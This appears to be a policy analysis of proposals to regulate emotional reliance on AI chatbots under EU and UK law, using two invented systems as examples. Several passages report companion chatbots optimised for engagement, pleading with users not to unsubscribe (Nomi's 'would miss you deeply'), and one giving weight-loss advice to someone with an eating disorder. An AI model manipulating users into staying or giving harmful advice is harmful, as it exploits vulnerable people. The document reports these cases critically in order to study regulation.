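Detecting emotional reliance means reading everyone's conversations, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, particularly if a provider keeps the results as a profile or uses them to increase engagement. The chats also describe partners, parents and friends who never agreed to the monitoring. In the example above, stored flags would wrongly label nearly a million people as emotionally dependent, and a record like that could be damaging if it leaked or came up in a custody dispute.

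Some of the technology for measuring emotional reliance already exists. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, and tests it on cases of self-harm and violence. Extending it to loneliness would be technically simple but harder to justify, because confiding in a chatbot every night isn't an emergency. Nguyen and colleagues recommend telling users about such monitoring, giving them some control over it and collecting as little data as possible. A provider could also delete each result after a few weeks and withhold it from its advertising and engagement teams.

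Users can avoid most of these measures by changing apps. If the woman spends 90 minutes on System A and then 90 minutes on System B, each provider records only 90 minutes, so neither the Chinese nor the New York reminder appears. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider monitoring their use. Regulators could close this gap only by having companies pool their records of who talks to which chatbot and for how long, which seems worse than the problem.

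Providers have reasons not to look for signs of dependence. If a duty begins only when a provider notices them, a company can avoid it by never checking, and a company that publishes its findings gives plaintiffs evidence to quote. The provider also chooses how readily its detector flags users. In the example, raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number of flags by almost four fifths. In practice, the stricter detector would usually also miss more overreliant users, without anyone outside the company knowing.

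Commercial goals can also discourage companies from looking for reliance. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. By that measure, a person who can't stop talking to the chatbot counts as a success. A law could reduce the advantage companies gain by not looking if it required every large provider to measure reliance with the same published method, whether or not the provider has noticed a problem. Testing the chatbot itself depends less on the company's goodwill, because an outside laboratory can open an account, run the simulated conversations and publish the transcripts without reading any real user's messages.

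## What other triggers have been proposed, and what speaks against them?

Researchers and governments have proposed several triggers that would bring a chatbot under stricter rules on emotional reliance without waiting for its provider to notice that reliance. Most would cover at least some products that are not sold as companions.

### Adding chatbots to the high-risk list

The most direct proposal is to add companionship to Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Rauh and colleagues want high-risk status for AI services with "significant relationship-forming potential". Two months later, seven of these nine researchers made a narrower proposal in the AI Accountability Lab's policy brief *AI Companions* (2026). The brief proposes a separate high-risk category for companion apps, which it distinguishes from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. System B, the invented companion app, would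 be high-risk under both proposals, but System A, the general assistant, would be high-risk only under the earlier one.

Providers would classify their own products, as they do for other uses on the list, and national authorities could check the classification. High-risk status would require impact assessments, human oversight, incident reports and monitoring after release, in addition to the notice already required of companion apps.

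Krook argues that therapeutic chatbots are a particular concern because people trust a chatbot more when it has a name, a face and a personality, and people who trust it are more likely to follow bad advice. Krook cites a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to someone with an eating disorder.

Rauh and colleagues suggest using the criteria in Article 7. That article lets the Commission add uses to the list without a new law, but only within the eight areas already on the list. Therapy might just fit under essential services, which mentions health care. Companionship doesn't obviously fit any of the eight, so the European Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act.

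If the list named companionship as a use, a provider could still avoid the high-risk duties by excluding that use. The phrase "relationship-forming potential" would prevent this, but it covers almost any current chatbot, so System A's provider would owe the full set of high-risk duties even for spreadsheet formulas. It is also hard to see how human oversight would work for a companion, since the overseer would have to read private conversations, whereas a recruiter can simply review a ranking before anyone misses out on a job.

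Legislators could respond by defining the category through features that an inspector can see. For example, three of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested award levels for the "relationship" with a character. A definition based on such features would be easy to apply, but it would exclude System A unless its provider added them.

### Classifying a chatbot by the role it plays

Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, would look at what a chatbot does for its users, whatever its maker says. Their main concern is medical-device law, which leaves wellness and companion apps alone as long as their makers avoid medical claims. They list five indicators that a chatbot deserves health-related scrutiny:

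- It answers distress with tailored advice or reassurance.
- It sustains a dialogue that resembles counselling, for example by suggesting coping strategies.
- It adapts to what it has learned about the user.
- People will foreseeably rely on it instead of professional care, or alongside it.
- Vulnerable people use it or are likely to.

A chatbot would not need to meet all five, and the maker's stated purpose would remain one factor. Device regulators would apply the test, and courts would settle disputes. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that language models with therapy-like functions should count as medical devices.

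EU case law is against Gennari and Palmieri. They cite two judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice treated the manufacturer's purpose as decisive. In one of them, *Brain Products* (2012), a product that recorded electrical activity in the human brain counted as a medical device only if its maker intended a medical use. Gennari and Palmieri hope that a national judge will ask the court to reconsider. They are encouraged by social media cases, including a US jury's verdict in March 2026 that held companies liable for addictive products. But the device regulation's definition refers to what the manufacturer intends, and a court can't easily ignore that wording.

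The test may also cover too much. System A meets all five indicators for at least some users, and so would nearly any general assistant with a memory. Gennari and Palmieri expect a companion to fall into the highest device class if its use could lead to someone's death. System A would then need an outside body's approval before it could be offered even for everyday tasks such as help with a tax return. Its provider might prefer to train it to refuse any conversation about distress, and the woman who writes to it at midnight would lose a kind answer and get no therapist in its place. The medical route has also been difficult commercially. Woebot, an American mental health chatbot that Gennari and Palmieri mention as a rare case of clinical validation, shut down in 2025.

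Gennari and Palmieri reply that they don't want every companion treated as a medical device. A regulator could also apply their indicators to one function at a time. System A's provider, for instance, might have to certify or remove a "therapist" persona but could leave the rest of the product alone. This would work well for the persona but less well for reliance that grows out of ordinary kindness, because emotional reliance isn't an illness and a test designed for health care would miss much of it.

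One proposed stopgap is for the Commission to designate companions as posing systemic risk under the AI Act. But that status applies to models, so in System B's case the duties would fall on the model's developer.

### A duty of care

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre think tank, proposes a duty of care for chatbots in emotionally sensitive contexts. "Observable use patterns" would trigger the duty, however the chatbot is marketed. Providers would have to involve clinicians in the design, monitor outcomes and refer users to professional care when appropriate. Their chatbots could not claim to be in love with users or plead with them to stay. Providers would also need a plan for closing a companion down and a way for users to take their data elsewhere, which would have helped the people who lost their characters on Doubao.

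A provider that didn't want these obligations would have to actively discourage health-related use. Otherwise the duty would protect the adult and the 15-year-old on both systems. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the duty wouldn't require anyone to prove a manipulative technique or significant harm.

Patterns of use are hard for a regulator to observe because they occur in private conversations and the provider holds the records. But the duty would apply to a product, so the regulator wouldn't need to know which users are lonely. An anonymous survey could establish that many people confide in ChatGPT, and several already have. Deciding how many people are enough to trigger the duty is harder, and Goutbeek doesn't set a threshold.

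#### What the Digital Fairness Act would do

Goutbeek was writing for the drafters of the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed seven months later, on 11 November 2026. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted a day after the proposal was published that the Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions. The proposal would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations on digital fairness. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) lists manipulative design, addictive features, subscriptions and AI agents among the subjects the proposal covers. A duty of care for emotional conversations is not on that list, though legislators could still add one.

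Some of the proposed rules could still help. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would apply to every business with an online interface, including providers of general assistants, whereas the Digital Services Act's similar ban covers only online platforms.

When Rauh and colleagues told the companion app Nomi they were going to unsubscribe, its reply included "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Keeping a subscription is economic behaviour, so Article 10 might well cover that reply. It is less clear whether it covers a plea that only keeps someone chatting for free.

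The proposal also describes vulnerable consumers more broadly than the AI Act does. It includes people facing a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement, which might cover someone going through a bad divorce.

The rules on addictive design look less suited to chatbots. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users would get an off switch for addictive features. People can switch off autoplay, but if they return to an assistant because it answers kindly, it isn't obvious what the switch would turn off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the network European Digital Rights, complains that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. An off switch has that weakness, since the people most attached to a feature are the least likely to disable it.

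#### Advertising as a trigger

Goutbeek would also restrict advertising on chatbots that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes, arguing that a company that sells advertising earns more the longer users stay and the more they reveal. A company that sells subscriptions benefits when users get what they need quickly, because they then use little computing power.

This argument has some merit, but the companion apps that Rauh and colleagues tested sell subscriptions and still encourage attachment. Replika even displays the user's companion behind its subscription screens. Ending free access would also affect the many people who use a general assistant for other things. Goutbeek's fallback, a ban on paid influence inside a chatbot's answers, is narrower and easier to defend. No major provider was selling such influence in April 2026.

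The Digital Fairness Act would address only part of this. Article 12 would prohibit companies from basing advertising on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health information, and from using profiles to target advertising at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. It would be illegal to target an advertisement at the woman because she had mentioned depression, but it might be legal to show her one for a dating app because she had mentioned her divorce.

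### Safety ratings modelled on car crash tests

Goutbeek proposes an independent body to find out how chatbots behave in long private conversations. It would be modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Euro NCAP can't ban a car, but buyers, fleet managers and insurers read its results. After the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it. A later comparison with real crashes found that the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

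The chatbot testing body would check for problems such as excessive agreement, guilt-inducing goodbyes and safety responses that weaken over a long session. Its ratings would cover both System A and System B and would not require a legal definition of a companion. Goutbeek wants the Digital Fairness Act to stop providers from obstructing these tests and to require providers to show consumers the results.

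One weakness of the comparison with cars is that some people want a chatbot that flatters them, while nobody wants a car that crumples. A low score for "excessive warmth" could even attract them, so the people most at risk might respond least to the ratings. The ratings would probably matter more to parents and schools, who choose for someone else.

It is also unclear what a good score would predict. Car researchers can compare star ratings with injuries, but nobody has yet shown that a chatbot's benchmark score predicts whether its users become dependent. Ratings need not wait for that evidence, since the comparison of car ratings with real crashes appeared only in 2010, thirteen years after the first ratings. A mistaken rating also does less damage than a mistaken legal classification, because it may lose a company some customers but doesn't force the product off the market.

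### The UK's plan for minors

The UK government plans to restrict "intimate functionalities" for minors on all chatbots. The restriction would depend on what the chatbot offers and on the user's age, so System A's provider couldn't avoid it by calling the system an assistant. Providers would have to identify minors and switch the functions off for them, presumably under the supervision of Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act. Parliament wrote that act in 2023 mainly for content that users share, search results and pornography, and a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old it loves them doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

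Much depends on what "intimate" means. If it covers only sexual and romantic role-play, providers can comply fairly easily, but the teenager's nightly conversations with System A would continue much as before. If it covers any expression of care, an assistant might have to answer a grieving child without warmth. A published list of functions, like those in New York and Connecticut, would reduce the uncertainty but would probably favour the narrow reading, because role-play is much easier to describe in a statute than excessive sympathy.

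### Reclassifying a chatbot after release

A law could also place a chatbot in a low tier at first and move it to a higher one if monitoring shows that people use it for something other than its stated purpose. Goutbeek's duty of care comes close to this. In a fuller version, providers would report regularly on how people use their products, and an authority would decide whether to reclassify those products.

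The AI Act requires monitoring after release only for systems that are already high-risk, so it doesn't oblige System A's provider to collect this information. General product safety law is an uncertain substitute. Gennari and Palmieri point out that it deals with software mainly as part of a physical product, and that psychological dependence doesn't resemble the injuries its drafters had in mind.

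The EU already moves services into a stricter tier after release based on their number of users. ChatGPT had been available for nearly four years when the Commission designated it under the Digital Services Act. Counting the people who use a chatbot for comfort would require a more complicated threshold. Suppose 5% of System A's 60 million users (3 million people) confide in it every week, as do 90% of System B's 300,000 users (270,000 people). A threshold of 10% of users would move only System B to the stricter tier, while a threshold of one million people would move only System A. To cover both, a law would have to apply the stricter tier to any system that meets either threshold.

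Reclassification also comes late, because people have already formed the habit of confiding in the product by the time a report shows it. Sudden changes to the product may then distress them, as the Chinese withdrawals distressed users. The provider would also have a reason to define "confiding" narrowly.

An authority could run its own anonymous surveys and give providers time to adapt. EU medicines law offers a rough precedent, since it requires drug companies to report side effects even when doctors prescribe a drug outside its approved uses. But doctors and pharmacies keep records of prescriptions, whereas usually only the provider and the user have a record of the chats.

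The table applies the proposals to the two invented products.

| Proposal | System A, the general assistant | System B, the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk status for "relationship-forming potential" | Probably covered | Covered |
| High-risk status for companion apps | Not covered | Covered |
| Functional test | Covered, at least for functions that resemble counselling | Covered if its conversations resemble counselling |
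| Duty of care | Covered once patterns of use show emotional reliance | Covered |
| UK plan | Intimate functions restricted for minors | Intimate functions restricted for minors |
| Reclassification after release | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |

### The case for keeping purpose tiers

Tiers based on purpose have an advantage over most of these proposals because a company can know its duties before it sells anything. Gennari and Palmieri want to give intended use less weight, but they concede that it provides legal certainty. Under their test, a company might learn from its customers' behaviour, after sales had begun, that its product was a medical device.

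This matters most to small firms. A three-person company building an AI Spanish tutor can read the high-risk list in an afternoon and see that conversation practice for adults isn't on it. If its duties depended on whether learners grew attached to the tutor, it would need surveys or software to find out, and perhaps a lawyer to interpret the results. Large companies can spread such costs over millions of users.

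Purpose tiers also protect privacy, because an inspector can apply them without reading anyone's messages. A product's stated purpose also gives some indication of how people use it. Goutbeek cites a figure of 93 minutes a day for the average Character.AI user, nearly eight times the length of the average ChatGPT session. Comparing a whole day with a single session exaggerates the gap, but people probably spend longer on companion apps.

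These arguments are strongest for single-purpose products. For general assistants, purpose tiers are less predictable than their defenders suggest, since lawyers still disagree about whether the Commission's draft guidelines would make a tool like ChatGPT high-risk. The cost of compliance is also low partly because a company can comply fully without finding out whether people depend on its product. The burden on the Spanish tutor is a good reason to exempt small or single-purpose tools from a new trigger, but a much weaker reason to let companies classify the largest assistants by their own descriptions of them.

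### Does risk regulation suit relationships?

A more basic objection to purpose tiers, and to most of the alternatives, is that the same hour of conversation can be good or bad depending on what it replaces. Goutbeek finds the outlook worrying if companions replace time with friends, family or therapists, and better if they replace time spent alone, on a waiting list or scrolling through social media. In a trial that Goutbeek cites, a therapy chatbot significantly reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. A tier can't reflect such differences because it is the same for every user.

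This objection is weaker than it seems, because crash tests are useful even though a car's danger also depends on who drives it and where. It is still a reason to look at how the law treats relationships in which one person depends on another. Therapists, for example, have professional duties towards each client, and Goutbeek's duty of care draws on that model. But a therapist can notice that a client has stopped mentioning her friends, while an AI provider could notice this about a user only by monitoring her conversations.

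Liability law applies after harm has occurred, so it doesn't depend on predicting harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Gennari and Palmieri write that a judge may presume a causal link when proving one would be extremely difficult for technical reasons. Defects are judged partly by foreseeable use, so a provider can't rely only on the purpose it states. However, the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and growing lonelier over a year of chatting with an AI would not normally qualify.

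Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues for narrow safeguards rather than broad restrictions. Crisis referrals and a ban on posing as a licensed therapist are examples. They address an identifiable failure, and a provider can apply them without deciding whether its product is a companion. Authorities could also use existing laws more. The AI Accountability Lab knows of only two data protection cases against companion apps, both brought by the Italian authority, and of no investigation under consumer law.

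Narrow safeguards would do little for the woman who talks to System A every night and is never in crisis. Their supporters can fairly reply that the trials so far don't show that a broader duty would help her either.
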